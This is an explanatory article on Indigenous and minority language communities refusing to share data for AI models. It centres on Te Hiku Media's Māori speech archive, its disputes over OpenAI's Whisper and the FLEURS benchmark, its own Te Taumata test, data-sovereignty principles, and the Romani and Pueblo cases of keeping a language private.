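# When language communities refuse to be modelled: data sovereignty, model coverage and what AI systems should do

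## What it means to model a language community, and to refuse

Te Hiku Media is a small non-profit radio station in the far north of New Zealand that broadcasts in te reo Māori, the Māori language. It gathered Māori recordings and used them to build speech-to-text software. Technology companies then tried to buy the rights, and the station refused, as Gazibara reports in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*. The public chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity still answer questions fluently in standard Māori, according to an IEEE Spectrum article that Pam (2026) reposted, *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values*. The article attributes this fluency to developers scraping (automatically copying from the web) text and audio from Māori communities and academics without permission.

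Similar disputes have arisen outside New Zealand. Some language communities withhold recordings, texts or permission from AI developers, and some object to any model of their language. Other people argue that leaving a language out of AI is an injustice to its speakers.

A language community is the people who speak, inherit or are reviving a language, whether or not one body represents them. Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) observe in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* that technologists tend to define a community more narrowly, by its ability to communicate fluently, although people can feel strongly attached to a language that nobody now speaks fluently. In New Zealand, only 4.3 percent of the population speaks Māori fluently, while about 30 percent can manage more than a few words or phrases, so the narrower definition would exclude most people who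 know some Māori.

People within the community also disagree. Te Ao Māori News' *Te Wiki o te Reo Māori* (2025) quotes an interviewee who thinks companies already have the language and that nobody can own it: "it's not a property right". Taiuru, who writes on Māori data and technology, praises Te Hiku's work but also sees a conflict of interest in its public opposition to Lionbridge, a company that deals in language data. It is therefore usually worth asking who made the decision when a community is said to have refused.

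### How a model comes to cover a language

A developer first gathers text for a chatbot, or recordings paired with correct transcripts for speech recognition. The transcripts are slow to make because somebody who knows the language has to listen and type. Training then adjusts the model until it predicts the next piece of text, or the right transcript, as well as it can. To measure the result, the developer runs the model on a test set, a collection of examples held back from training.

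Training data is split very unevenly between languages. English is the first language of about 5% of the world's people, yet it made up 93% of the training data for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, as Smart and colleagues note. OpenAI trained Whisper, the speech recognition system it released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Only 1,381 of those hours, or about 0.2%, were in Māori, according to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site.

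Researchers call a language low-resource when it has too little usable material to train and test a model. The term does not refer directly to the number of speakers. Latin has hardly any speakers but enough text for Google Translate, as Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson (2024) point out in *It's how you do things that matters*. They prefer "under-served", which attributes the failing to technologists. In *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, Mahelona (2022), who works at Te Hiku, finds it insulting to call a community low-resource while it still has living native speakers, and says "under-resourced" instead.

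A University of Waikato report, *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, describes an attempt to adapt freely available models to Māori on ordinary desktop hardware. The Māori portion of one large public web collection was poor, and much of it was not Māori, so the researchers filled gaps with machine translation. After further training on this mixture, Meta's Llama 2 sometimes answered in English and sometimes repeated one word without end. It also described the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown, as a pact between India and Asia. Another model, whose original training data were all in English, could not produce vowels with macrons, the bars that mark long vowels in Māori, and so wrote "tngata" for "tāngata" (people). These were small models from 2024 or earlier, and the large companies' chatbots do far better, but such failures are typical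 when a developer has little good text to work with.

For speech recognition the standard measure of quality is word error rate. The tester compares the model's transcript with a correct one and counts the words the model substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), then divides by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says a ten-word sentence, and the model gets one word wrong, leaves one out and adds none. The score is (1 + 1 + 0) / 10, or 20%. Lower is better, and a model that adds enough extra words can score above 100%.

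Word error rate weighs every word equally, but some words may matter more to a language community. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024), written by Te Hiku's own engineers and language specialists, describes an example. The team retrained its speech recogniser to handle changes of speaker better, and the word error rate improved. But native speakers in the station's region often pronounce "wh" as "h", and the new version began to make mistakes with this pronunciation, turning "whakamua" (forward) into "haka mua", which means nothing. The new version also confused two common words, "ko" and "kua", but the output was still grammatical, and the team would have released the model with that fault. The team held the release back over "wh" because a model that got the local pronunciation wrong did not represent the people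 it was for, even with a better error rate.

Word error rate also needs a single correct answer to compare against, and a chatbot's reply doesn't have one. Smart and colleagues note that nobody knows how to formally define a "good" translation. So fluent speakers have to judge a chatbot's Māori, and a company that covers a hundred languages is unlikely to employ fluent speakers of most of them.

Model coverage is the set of languages and cultural domains that a model handles, and how well it handles each. It is therefore a matter of degree. A chatbot may write the Māori taught in schools well but a regional dialect badly. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato who is building a synthetic voice for one dialect, told Te Ao Māori News (*University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led sovereign AI*, 2026) that the richness of the language lies in the dialects.

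### Five things a community may refuse

A refusal is a community's decision to withhold data, limit its use, or object to the existence of a model of its language. Refusals can rest on at least five different objections. People often conflate them, but a measure that satisfies one may not address another.

The simplest form of refusal is to withhold data, as Te Hiku did. The holder can enforce this itself by keeping the archive and controlling who copies it. This works only for material that has not already left the holder's control.

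A community may instead share its data but object to commercial or outside use of it. A tribe might let a university study its recordings but not want a company to sell a product built on them. Because others already have access to the data, the remedy is a licence or contract that names the permitted uses, along with a way to detect breaches and act on them. Keegan and Kingsley Eng, then a master's student, worked under strict terms of this kind, which required that the speakers of the dialect continue to own the synthetic voice and everything that went into it.

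Scraping public material raises a different problem, because nobody is asked and so nobody can decline. RNZ's *How will ChatGPT impact te reo Māori?* (2023) reports that Keegan tested ChatGPT in June 2023, found its Māori "scarily good" and asked where OpenAI had got the data. He supposed it came from social media. Broadcasters and social media users who publish in Māori can withhold their material only by ceasing to publish. Any other remedy depends on developers disclosing their sources and honouring requests not to scrape, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

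Some communities object to outsiders writing down or learning their language. Such objections are older than AI and are directed mostly at linguists, teachers, publishers and archives. The remedy is rules about who may record, teach and consult. Archives already have such rules for some cultural material, though an objection to recording a whole language goes much further. The Smithsonian Institution's 2019 directive on digital access, for example, recognises items that a community regards as the private domain of certain individuals or clans, or as requiring a certain level of knowledge to view.

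Last, a community may object to any outside model of its language, however the developer obtained the data. In 2023 Keegan called chatbot Māori a form of colonisation and told 1News (*AI chat bots can now write in te reo Māori*, 2023): "This overseas entity is telling us how our language should be." Paying for the data would not resolve this objection. Nor would better grammar, which might make the problem worse because people defer more readily to a fluent machine. Only the developer can remedy this, by removing the language, having the system decline to use it, or giving the community real authority over how the model uses it. Keegan seems to have moved towards the third option. At a 2025 forum that Royal Society Te Apārangi summarised, he doubted that anyone could stop people from learning Māori with AI, and discussed having iwi (Māori tribes) govern future Māori systems.

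Demands for a say in AI development can be mistaken for refusals. In October 2026 the board responsible for promoting New Zealand Sign Language called for more Deaf people, including Deaf Māori, to take part in building AI that uses the language. Dalton-Reedy (2026), in *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language*, reports the board's chair's worry that wrong signs could do serious harm in hospitals and courts. This demand for oversight comes from a language community that is not defined by being Indigenous, which matters because most existing principles are written for Indigenous peoples.

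### Sovereignty, principles and consent

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples have authority over data about them and from them. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) also applies this claim to data about Indigenous peoples' territories and ways of life, and counts oral histories, stories and ancestral knowledge as data. Language recordings are clearly covered, since they usually contain several of these kinds of data.

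The CARE principles, which date from 2019, are the best-known general statement of the claim. The letters stand for collective benefit (the data should benefit the people they come from), authority to control (those people decide how others govern and use the data), responsibility (users of the data owe them a respectful relationship and help in building their own capacity) and ethics (they judge the harms and benefits by their own values). The drafters meant CARE to complement an existing open-science standard that data should be easy to find and reuse. *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025), from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, which publishes CARE, calls the principles a minimum, gives priority to a people's own rules where they exist, and extends CARE to data that others have already collected. On that reading, a developer cannot set CARE aside merely because it already has the recordings.

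OCAP is an older set of principles, dating from 1998, that belongs specifically to First Nations in Canada. *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*, by the First Nations Information Governance Centre, explains the four letters. Ownership means that a community owns its information collectively, as a person owns personal information. Control covers every stage of research and information management. Access means that First Nations can obtain data about themselves no matter who holds it. Possession is physical control of the data, which the Centre treats as the means of asserting and protecting ownership. Te Hiku's refusal to sell makes sense in these terms, since a community that gives up possession has to rely on whoever holds the data to respect its ownership, control and access.

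Some people who make such claims think in terms of guardianship rather than property. The Māori concept of kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, is a duty to care for something rather than a title to it. Te Hiku applies it to data in the article *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports that the Māori technologist Amber Craig likewise describes information as a living treasure that people steward but do not own. This weakens the reply that nobody can own a language, because a guardian does not have to claim ownership.

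Free, prior and informed consent is a narrower idea, a standard for how to ask. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, defines each term in *Free, Prior and Informed Consent (FPIC)*. "Free" means without coercion, manipulation or an outsider's deadline. "Prior" means well before anyone authorises or begins the activity. "Informed" means that the people concerned receive the relevant information beforehand and while the project runs. They decide collectively, through their own customary process, and can withhold or withdraw consent at any point. Model training fits this standard badly in two ways. Scraping collects data without asking first, so consent cannot be prior. Withdrawal is simple for a recording in an archive but hard once a model has trained on it, because deleting the file does not change the model.

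### What refusal costs, and whom

Less data in a language usually means a worse model of it, though cross-lingual transfer, a model's use of what it learned from some languages to handle another, can make up for part of a shortage. The word error rate of Te Hiku's recogniser fell from 27% to 10% as its training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, but the station also changed the model's architecture over that period, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the extra data. The fix for the "wh" fault may be better evidence. The team added about 90 hours of recordings rich in regional speech and more than 500 hours of synthetic audio that switched between languages, and the model's performance recovered. An outside developer is likely to lack such regional recordings if the community keeps them back.

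Speakers bear the loss when their community refuses, but they also keep whatever the refusal protects. A service that works poorly or not at all in their language pushes them towards one in which it works well. An article on Te Hiku carried by 1619 Education describes this as coercion to speak dominant languages. Refusal can protect control over sacred or private knowledge, the survival of dialects, and a say in who profits. In several sets of Indigenous data principles, Cooper and colleagues find the same tension between keeping sovereignty over language data and adopting technology that could help revive a language.

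Refusal may benefit some people and harm others. An elder who guards an archive may lose little from a bad chatbot, while a learner in a distant city with no fluent relatives might lose a good deal. That learner is also least able to tell when the chatbot's Māori is wrong. The trade-off also assumes that refusing deprives a model of data, which is doubtful wherever developers can find data in the language elsewhere.

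People who have thought about these cases divide, roughly, into three positions:

- A community has the right to refuse, and developers should respect a refusal even if their models then cover the language badly or not at all.
- AI should cover every language as well as it can, because exclusion harms the people who speak the ones left out.
- Communities should share data, or build models themselves, on terms that they set and can enforce.

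## Te Hiku Media and the Māori speech recordings

Te Hiku's recordings began as radio programmes, long before the station trained any model. The New Zealand government made Māori an official language in 1987 and began to fund tribal radio stations three years later. Te Hiku started in December 1990 in the small northern town of Kaitaia, and it belongs collectively to five iwi of the Far North. The station's own history, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), describes a programme on which Cissy Midtgard interviewed elders who were native speakers about various subjects. The station valued the interviews for the way the elders spoke, which it hoped to revive in the region. Staff also took tape recorders, and later video cameras, to community meetings.

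Such speech had become rare. An 1867 law required schools to teach Māori children only in English, and schools shamed and even beat pupils who spoke Māori. Later, as families moved to the cities, the share of Māori who spoke the language fell from 90% to 12% within a generation, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). The archive holds the voice of Raiha Moeroa, born in the late nineteenth century, whose Māori had hardly any English influence. Moeroa's grandchild Peter-Lucas Jones is now Te Hiku's chief executive and runs the station with its chief technology officer, Keoni Mahelona, a Hawaiian with an engineering background.

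About 84% of the five iwi's members live outside the Far North. Jones wanted people to be able to hear the archive wherever they were, and the iwi agreed. He and Mahelona decided against YouTube and Facebook because they did not want to give either company a licence to use the recordings. In its history, Te Hiku cites Google's terms of service, which let the company make derivative works from what people upload, and gives training machine learning systems as an example. The station built its own site instead and launched it in 2014. This was Te Hiku's first refusal, and it came some years before the station had a speech model.

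### A competition for recordings

By 2017 the station had digitised thousands of hours of audio. It also wanted transcripts, so that learners could read along and look up unfamiliar expressions. But few people knew the language well enough to transcribe the elders, and those who did found it slow work. Software could have helped, but nobody had made any for Māori.

That year Google joined Vodafone and the Māori Language Commission in a narrower project, a Māori Language Week campaign called Say it Tika. The campaign produced a list of more than 67,000 place names for an app to help people pronounce them. Google eventually told its partners that it could not deliver because its voice platform could not recognise Māori. Jones concluded in Waatea News' *Māori beat Google at machine learning* (2022) that "we need to help ourselves", and added that big technology companies are sometimes more interested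 in marketing their products than in helping Indigenous people. In slides for a 2022 talk, Mahelona said more mildly that the companies did not yet see an economic opportunity, so Te Hiku had to build its own models.

That took recordings paired with correct text. Te Hiku had few transcribers, so it started from the text. In 2018, with a grant from the Ka Hao Fund, it drew up sentences that covered the full range of Māori sounds and asked people to record themselves reading them. Nobody had to transcribe the recordings, and learners who could not have transcribed an elder could still read out a sentence.

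The station turned this into a competition with a $5,000 prize and contacted every Māori community group it could find, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams. The Pulitzer Center reports that about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings in ten days, or 310 hours of speech. That is an average of 80 recordings a person, each about five and a half seconds long. One educator, Te Mihinga Komene, recorded 4,000 phrases.

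Komene recalled Te Hiku's promise to look after the recordings as a guardian while contributors still owned their audio. Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist who joined the project, thought that only a Māori organisation could have managed it, though that is hard to prove. The promise matters for what came later because selling the recordings to a company would have broken it.

The crowd-sourced collection grew to nearly 400 hours. Te Hiku used it to train its first Māori speech recogniser, building on open-source software from Mozilla.

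### The offers, and Te Hiku's reasons for refusing

Soon after the first version of the recording app appeared, a US translation company asked Māori speakers and academics for voice recordings to use in a real-time translation service. *How AI is helping revitalise indigenous languages*, an article from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reports that Te Hiku's team regarded the request as "indigenous data theft", but does not name the company. It was probably Lionbridge, which Taiuru identifies as the company Te Hiku criticised in a video.

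According to ITU, the company approached individual speakers and did not try to buy the archive. Calling it "theft" to ask people to record their own voices makes sense only if recordings of a language belong partly to everyone whose language it is, so that no single speaker can sign them away. Te Hiku's statements suggest that it holds this view. But the view gives it no practical control over speakers who disagree, and a company that fails to get the archive can still try to assemble a substitute from willing individuals. The Pulitzer Center reports that the language-learning company Duolingo also worked with Māori speakers to acquire data.

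Jones said in 2023 that Te Hiku had turned down several other companies that approached it wanting to commercialise its data, according to Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*.

Te Hiku's leaders have given several reasons for refusing. One is about money. "If we give corporates access to our data, they will definitely profit from it," Mahelona told an audience convened by ITU, adding that Māori would then have the "privilege" of paying for products made from their own ancestors' knowledge. Another is historical. Mahelona compared Duolingo's plan to "taking our land and selling it back to us", and Jones objected that the sellers would be the same people who had beaten the language out of Māori mouths. Duolingo is a recent American company and had no part in those beatings, so the complaint makes more sense as one about a sequence, in which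 English-speaking institutions suppressed the language and English-speaking companies then charge for access to it.

Jones's most general reason is that the decision belongs to Māori. "Ultimately, it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori," Jones told Context, referring to Apple's voice assistant. A company could address the complaint about money by sharing its revenue, but that would not settle who has the authority to give permission.

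Te Hiku also declines to release its data as open source. It argues in *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* that most Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from open-source technology, so a free release would mainly help those who already have engineers and computers. But the station also recognises that communities withholding knowledge to protect it may keep it from their own people, so that nobody passes it on. Te Hiku therefore keeps the recordings and offers most of its tools to outside developers through an online service. A licence based on guardianship governs any access to the data.

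The station does not rule out working with the big companies in future. The Pulitzer Center reports that Jones and Mahelona expect to need them if Māori voice assistants are ever to run on ordinary phones. Kevin Scannell, a computer scientist who works on Irish, told the Center that a website that reads text aloud is useful but not the same as having the feature on everybody's phone.

### Whisper

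OpenAI released the Whisper models on 21 September 2022 for anyone to use. It had collected audio from the web, including the 1,381 hours it labelled as Māori, rather than asking Te Hiku for recordings.

Four members of Te Hiku's team replied in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023), a post on the blog of Papa Reo, the station's language technology project. They asked where the developers of systems like Whisper got their Indigenous data, who gave them access to it, and who gave them the right to make something new from it and release the result as open source. Willison (2023), a programmer, quoted these questions in a blog entry recommending the post.

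The question about open source is the most awkward for OpenAI, because giving Whisper away would ordinarily count in its favour. Nobody was directly selling the Māori language back to Māori people. But a free release lets any company build a Māori product without asking, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. OpenAI did not respond when Context asked for comment. Jones told Context that generative AI could "absolutely assist" in reviving Indigenous languages, but found it "concerning" that a non-Māori organisation had released a speech model of Māori.

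The team also fine-tuned Whisper to test what it could do with better data, continuing its training on a smaller, specialised collection of Māori and New Zealand English recordings that Te Hiku held under its guardianship licence. According to Best of AI's summary of the post, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, the word error rate fell substantially, and the adapted model also added punctuation and kept closer to the speakers' exact words. Te Hiku nevertheless said that, for ethical reasons, it would not use such a model in production.

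The experiment suggests that the scraped audio had left a large gap in Whisper's Māori, and that the station's recordings could fill much of it. The archive was therefore valuable even to a company that already had 680,000 hours of audio. Te Hiku also knew what it was giving up by refusing, since it had a much improved model and chose not to use it.

### The request to remove Māori

A user of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, publicly asked for the Māori language to be removed from Whisper. In *Māori language governance & removal*, the user, mmitchell, proposed working with Māori to clarify how others could and could not use their data, and retraining Whisper without the language and releasing it again. mmitchell offered this in the spirit of kaitiakitanga, while admitting to a "likely botched interpretation" of the idea.

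Another user, sanchit-gandhi, replied that the request had been posted on the page for an English-only version, but confirmed that the multilingual versions had been trained on about 1,400 hours of Māori. OpenAI had scraped that audio from the web, like the rest of the training audio. It had published eleven trained models but not the dataset, so only OpenAI could retrain them. sanchit-gandhi also described a setting that would stop a copy of the model from producing Māori transcripts, though it would not remove anything the model had learned.

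Mahelona, Te Hiku's representative, then joined the discussion and asked what data the developers had used, where it came from and how they had obtained it. Mahelona did not ask for removal, and said explicitly that Te Hiku was not asking for access to the data. Someone else had proposed deletion, apparently on behalf of Māori, and disclosure is a much smaller request. It would therefore be a mistake to cite this exchange as a case of Māori demanding that OpenAI delete their language.

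Even so, the exchange made little progress. The person answering had no access to the training data and could only repeat the few details OpenAI had published. OpenAI, the only party that could have retrained the model or named its sources, did not take part.

Mahelona also asked about FLEURS, a public set of recordings in 101 languages. OpenAI had used it to evaluate Whisper but had not trained the model on it. Sanchit-gandhi explained that native speakers had read out translated sentences, and called the paper describing the dataset "very transparent". Te Hiku's staff went through the Māori portion and judged it much more harshly.

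### What Te Hiku found in FLEURS

Their assessment appeared in *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, a paper by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference. FLEURS uses 2,009 of the 3,001 sentences in FLoRes-101, an older translation benchmark whose makers selected the sentences from Wikipedia and had professional translators put them into 101 languages. Te Hiku's specialists assessed the Māori text and recordings as they would a student's work.

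They found mistakes typical of beginners and intermediate learners. Translators had followed English sentence structure, misused common particles and put macrons on the wrong vowels. One translator wrote "taumaha" for heavy traffic, but the word describes something physically or emotionally heavy, and Māori has other words for congestion. Only four people seem to have made the recordings, and two of them pronounced Māori poorly.

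The readers also make mistakes. In one sentence, the speaker says "haehae" (to tear) where the text has "hiahia" (to want), and makes several smaller slips nearby. The speaker gets five of the fifteen words that Duncan and colleagues quote from this sentence wrong. The test compares a model's output with the written text, so a model that transcribed exactly what the speaker said would have a word error rate of 5/15, or 33%. A model that ignored the audio and guessed the intended sentence would have a lower error rate. If there are enough recordings like this one, a lower error rate on FLEURS does not reliably mean more accurate transcription.

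Some of the other complaints are about the material's design. It mentions Māori people in only four places, always in connection with their arrival in New Zealand about 800 years ago, and includes nothing about Māori life today. The language is formal throughout. A careful translator could have fixed the grammar but not these problems, because every language gets the same sentences so that developers can compare languages. Developers building one model for a hundred languages can reasonably want that comparison, but it is much less useful to a station that wants to transcribe its elders.

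### How Te Hiku built its own test

The station called its benchmark Te Taumata. Its specialists drew most of the material from the archive. They began with the group that mattered most to them, four native speakers born before 1930 who had learned Māori in homes with little English. This part of the test is called Native Sound. Some of the four had worked in education, broadcasting or politics, while others spoke the informal Māori of the home.

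The team also added younger people who had learned Māori as children, through immersion schooling and similar programmes, and people who had learned it later as a second language. There seem to be three men and three women in each group. Eight more speakers provide New Zealand English, chosen for what the authors call "true Kiwi accents", because developers rarely train English recognisers on that accent. The last thirteen switch between Māori and English. The team could find this kind of speech mainly in recordings of community gatherings, where men do most of the speaking, so ten of the thirteen are men.

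One person transcribed each recording and a senior language expert reviewed it. When the audio was hard to make out, the two discussed it and agreed on a text, using their knowledge of the language and subject. They followed written rules on spelling, numbers and where to divide the speech. Native speakers tend to speak slowly, and software may mistake a pause for the end of a sentence, so the reviewers kept whole thoughts together. They also kept the very short replies, such as "āe" (yes), that are common in real conversations.

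The result is about ten and a half hours of speech. The elders talk about their childhoods, going to war and forgotten plants that eased pain, and the younger speakers about politics, entertainment, healthcare and education. Duncan and colleagues counted what each test contains:

| | Te Taumata | FLEURS (Māori) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 4,835 | 1,211 |
| Unique sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Words | 89,277 | 30,794 |
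| Unique words | 6,402 | 2,033 |
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |

Almost two thirds of the FLEURS sentences are repeats, as one would expect when several people read from the same list.

### The results

The team used Te Taumata to track its own recogniser across versions and to compare it with two multilingual systems, OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's MMS. Since the competition, the team had trained Te Hiku's model from scratch on the station's own data, and it now handled English as well as Māori because so many speakers mix the two. They say data sovereignty obliges them to use only recordings collected with proper permission.

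The new model is also small, with 120 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), against 1,000 million for MMS and 1,550 million for the large versions of Whisper. It has less to learn because it covers two languages rather than dozens, so the difference in size is only partly due to efficiency. The smaller size makes it easier for a community organisation to train and run such a system itself. Te Hiku did its earlier work on a machine it had bought at half price and kept on a rack in Kaitaia.

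Te Hiku's main result is a fall in word error rate from 27% to 10%. As its models improved on Native Sound, they became slightly less accurate on younger first-language speakers and on mixed Māori and English. Duncan and colleagues call this acceptable because the native sound is the language community's priority.

The paper notes that second-language learners and younger first-language speakers are the largest groups of Māori speakers and the most likely to use speech technology. A company would probably have tuned its model for them, but Te Hiku was building a tool to revive the language and wanted learners to aspire to the older sound. Jones told NIRS News, in *Maori led program shows how AI can keep Indigenous languages alive*, that one goal is to remove the influence of English on Māori, and distinguished natural change in a language from assimilation. Someone who regards the speech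 of young Māori as simply how the language sounds now might well prefer a different trade-off.

The models also got steadily worse on FLEURS as they got better on Native Sound. The authors suggest that this could be because FLEURS lacks the older kind of speech, and they take the decline as further evidence that the test is unfit for their purpose. The misread sentences could also be part of the explanation, if the newer models transcribed more faithfully what the speakers said. Or the models may have become worse at some kinds of Māori, such as formal prose read aloud by less fluent speakers, and the slip in performance on younger speakers gives this some support. The scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Still, a developer who chose between versions by their FLEURS scores would have rejected the ones that Te Hiku thought best.

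### How much the results prove

Te Hiku's dataset, gathered with consent, beat a much larger one gathered without it, but Te Hiku probably had more data in Māori. Its 5,000 hours of training data are less than 1% of Whisper's 680,000, but more than three times the 1,381 hours that OpenAI labelled as Māori. Some of Te Hiku's total is English and some may be synthetic, but about 3,500 hours would remain without the 930 hours of English and the 500 or so synthetic hours that Leoni and colleagues mention.

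Consent does not in itself make a recording more useful for training. It seems to have helped Te Hiku indirectly, since people who trusted the station gave it recordings of their voices, and staff who knew the speakers could transcribe them properly. A company that scrapes the web will find those advantages hard to copy. But a company that somehow acquired the same archive and transcripts would presumably get much the same accuracy, as the fine-tuned version of Whisper suggests. The more defensible claim is that good recordings of the right speakers can make up for having much less audio overall, and that Te Hiku obtained such recordings because people trusted it.

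Te Taumata is also limited as evidence. Te Hiku wrote the test and drew both it and much of its model's training data from one archive, which gives the model an advantage with that archive's accents, subjects and recording conditions. The authors acknowledge a bias towards the Māori of the far north and plan to add other dialects. Native Sound, the part they care about most, uses four voices, the same number as FLEURS. The four are far better speakers, but a model could do well on them and still struggle with an elder from another region.

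Outsiders cannot check any of this, including the 10% figure, because Te Hiku keeps the benchmark private to protect the community's sovereignty over it. Keeping it private also helps prevent developers from training on it, deliberately or not, which would make its scores unreliable. Duncan and colleagues say that others working on Māori speech recognition contact them to share tools and benchmarks, so independent testing by agreement seems possible.

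Other sources give different accuracy figures for Te Hiku's models. The Pulitzer Center gives 86% for the first model, and NVIDIA, the chipmaker whose software Te Hiku uses, gives 92% for a later one in a blog post by Lee, *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. If these are percentages of words transcribed correctly, the error rates are about 14% and 8%, but Te Hiku's paper reports 27% for its first model. The most likely explanation is that the tests were different, in which case these figures can't be used together to measure progress. For the same reason, a company's score on FLEURS can't be compared directly with Te Hiku's score on Te Taumata.

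### Te Hiku's work since 2024

By 2024 Jones's criticism of the big companies had shifted somewhat, from where they got their data to who makes their tools. Jones told Scoop (2024) it was unacceptable that the tools still lagged in pronouncing Māori, and that the larger problem was that no proficient speakers helped make them. Hiring such speakers would be a fairly modest change for a large company and would not require access to Te Hiku's archive.

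Te Hiku has also used other people's recordings on agreed terms. In September 2024 RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, announced a joint project with the station (*Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools*, 2024). They agreed that nobody would profit from access to the recordings, that the project would use only material already broadcast without restrictions, and that nobody would reuse it beyond what the parties had agreed. They would also review whether the tools had become better at dialects and at names no longer in use. Te Hiku evidently accepts limits on its own use of data much like those it wants companies to accept.

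Pronunciation remains a large part of Te Hiku Media's work. In 2022 it launched Rongo, an app for practising spoken Māori in private. A $1 million project announced in August 2025 will build another pronunciation tool with the station, according to the University of Auckland's *AI tool to improve te reo Māori pronunciation gets $1m boost* (2025). In a separate government-funded project, Te Hiku proposes to use its bilingual transcription to help researchers bring together Māori and English sources on adapting to climate change.

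Te Hiku Media's biggest project is still Papa Reo, which The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* (November 2025) describes as meant to let smaller Indigenous communities build their own speech tools. Some evidence suggests this can work. A Cook Islands researcher started from Te Hiku's Māori data and reached roughly 70% accuracy in a related language with only tens of hours of new recordings, the Pulitzer Center reports. At the University of Waikato, Keegan and Eng needed under eight hours of good recordings for their synthetic Māori voice, according to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026), a repost of the IEEE Spectrum article. Making a synthetic voice is a different task from recognising many people's speech, but both results suggest that a community may need less data than developers usually assume.

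Te Hiku's funding may be harder to reproduce. Scoop's *Te Hiku Media Launch 'Rongo' To Support The Correct Pronunciation* reports that in 2019 the government awarded Papa Reo $13 million over seven years, a term that ends in about 2026. Māori also has tens of thousands of fluent speakers and official status. Jason Edward Lewis, who co-organises a network of Indigenous people working on AI, told the Pulitzer Center that most other communities are too small for such "happy accidents". Makah, a language of the Pacific Northwest of the United States, has only about a dozen speakers left. The technologists now trying to build speech recognition for Makah had not considered it until they heard what Te Hiku had done.

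## Communities that keep their language from outsiders

Te Hiku keeps its recordings from companies, but it also builds Māori speech software and wants people to use it. Other communities have objected to what many people would regard as ordinary support for a minority language, such as school lessons, a dictionary, an encyclopedia article or a translation of Windows. Five such disputes, in Germany, New Mexico, Tasmania, Chile and the Dakotas, began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so the objections did not start as reactions to chatbots.

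### Romani in Germany

Between 70,000 and 150,000 Sinti and Roma live in Germany. Most Roma in German-speaking countries call themselves Sinti, and their ancestors arrived in the early fifteenth century. They speak a variety of Romani, a relative of Sanskrit, with a strong German influence. Goethe-Institut's *Preferably only spoken* reports that many Sinti and Roma think Romani should be spoken mainly within the group, and do not want schools to teach it or academics to study it.

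The objection to outsiders learning Romani goes back to the Nazi period, when race researchers learned the language to question Sinti and Roma more effectively and spy on them. The regime then murdered Sinti and Roma in a genocide. The researchers did harm because they knew Romani well enough to use it, so the objection isn't about outsiders making mistakes.

Later scholars did little to repair the damage. According to the Institute, non-Roma ran all the projects to create a written or standard Romani in Austria, the Soviet Union and Poland, mostly without actively involving Sinti and Roma. Survivors of the genocide and their descendants have published many memoirs since the 1980s, but in German, some of them translated from Romani. They therefore seem more reluctant to share their language than their history.

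Other Sinti and Roma want more openness. Efforts to preserve the language have grown since the 1990s, and most now come from within the minority. Some groups want to make Romani more widely known, including on the internet, because they fear losing it. About a quarter of Roma no longer speak it as their native language, largely because of marginalisation and forced assimilation. The Institute does not estimate how many people hold each view.

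Some time after mid-2016, the Institute reported that German schools did not teach Romani and universities did not offer it as a subject. Those who wanted to keep the language private had largely got their way, although the education system might have neglected Romani even if they had not objected.

### Writing in the New Mexico pueblos

The Pueblo nations, nineteen of which are in New Mexico, are Indigenous communities that have a reputation for guarding their ceremonies and languages. Erin Debenport, a linguistic anthropologist, has worked with Pueblo language programmes since 2003. Debenport uses invented names for the communities and for their language, which she calls "Keiwa", and publishes none of its words.

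Debenport's book *Fixing the Books* describes how "San Ramón", a community of about 500 people, decided to write its language down for the first time. The language programme settled on an alphabet in early 2003, then produced a Keiwa-English dictionary and lessons for young adults. The tribe ran the project and controlled who received the materials.

Some members still thought writing was dangerous. They worried that cultural knowledge would reach the wrong people, that the language would become standardised, and that the religious system would suffer. The dictionary's example sentences were written to teach proper conduct and local knowledge as well as grammar, and anyone who obtained a copy could read them out of context.

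The community also knew of an earlier case. The director of the language programme took Debenport into an office, checked that nobody else was listening, and brought out *Isleta Paintings*, a 1962 book by the anthropologist Elsie Clews Parsons. It reproduces paintings of ceremonies inside a kiva, the central ritual space of a pueblo, along with written words in a Pueblo language. Parsons had apparently bought the paintings from someone recently paroled and short of money. The director said, "The artist's family still catches hell for this."

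San Ramón eventually returned to teaching by speech alone. In *Business as Usual?*, Debenport (2025) reports that a tribal administration outlawed writing the language and that the programme set the dictionary aside. The programme now concentrates on a summer conversation course for all ages. A lack of money probably does not explain the change, since the tribe owns a casino with more than 2,000 employees and pays for its members' private schooling and college.

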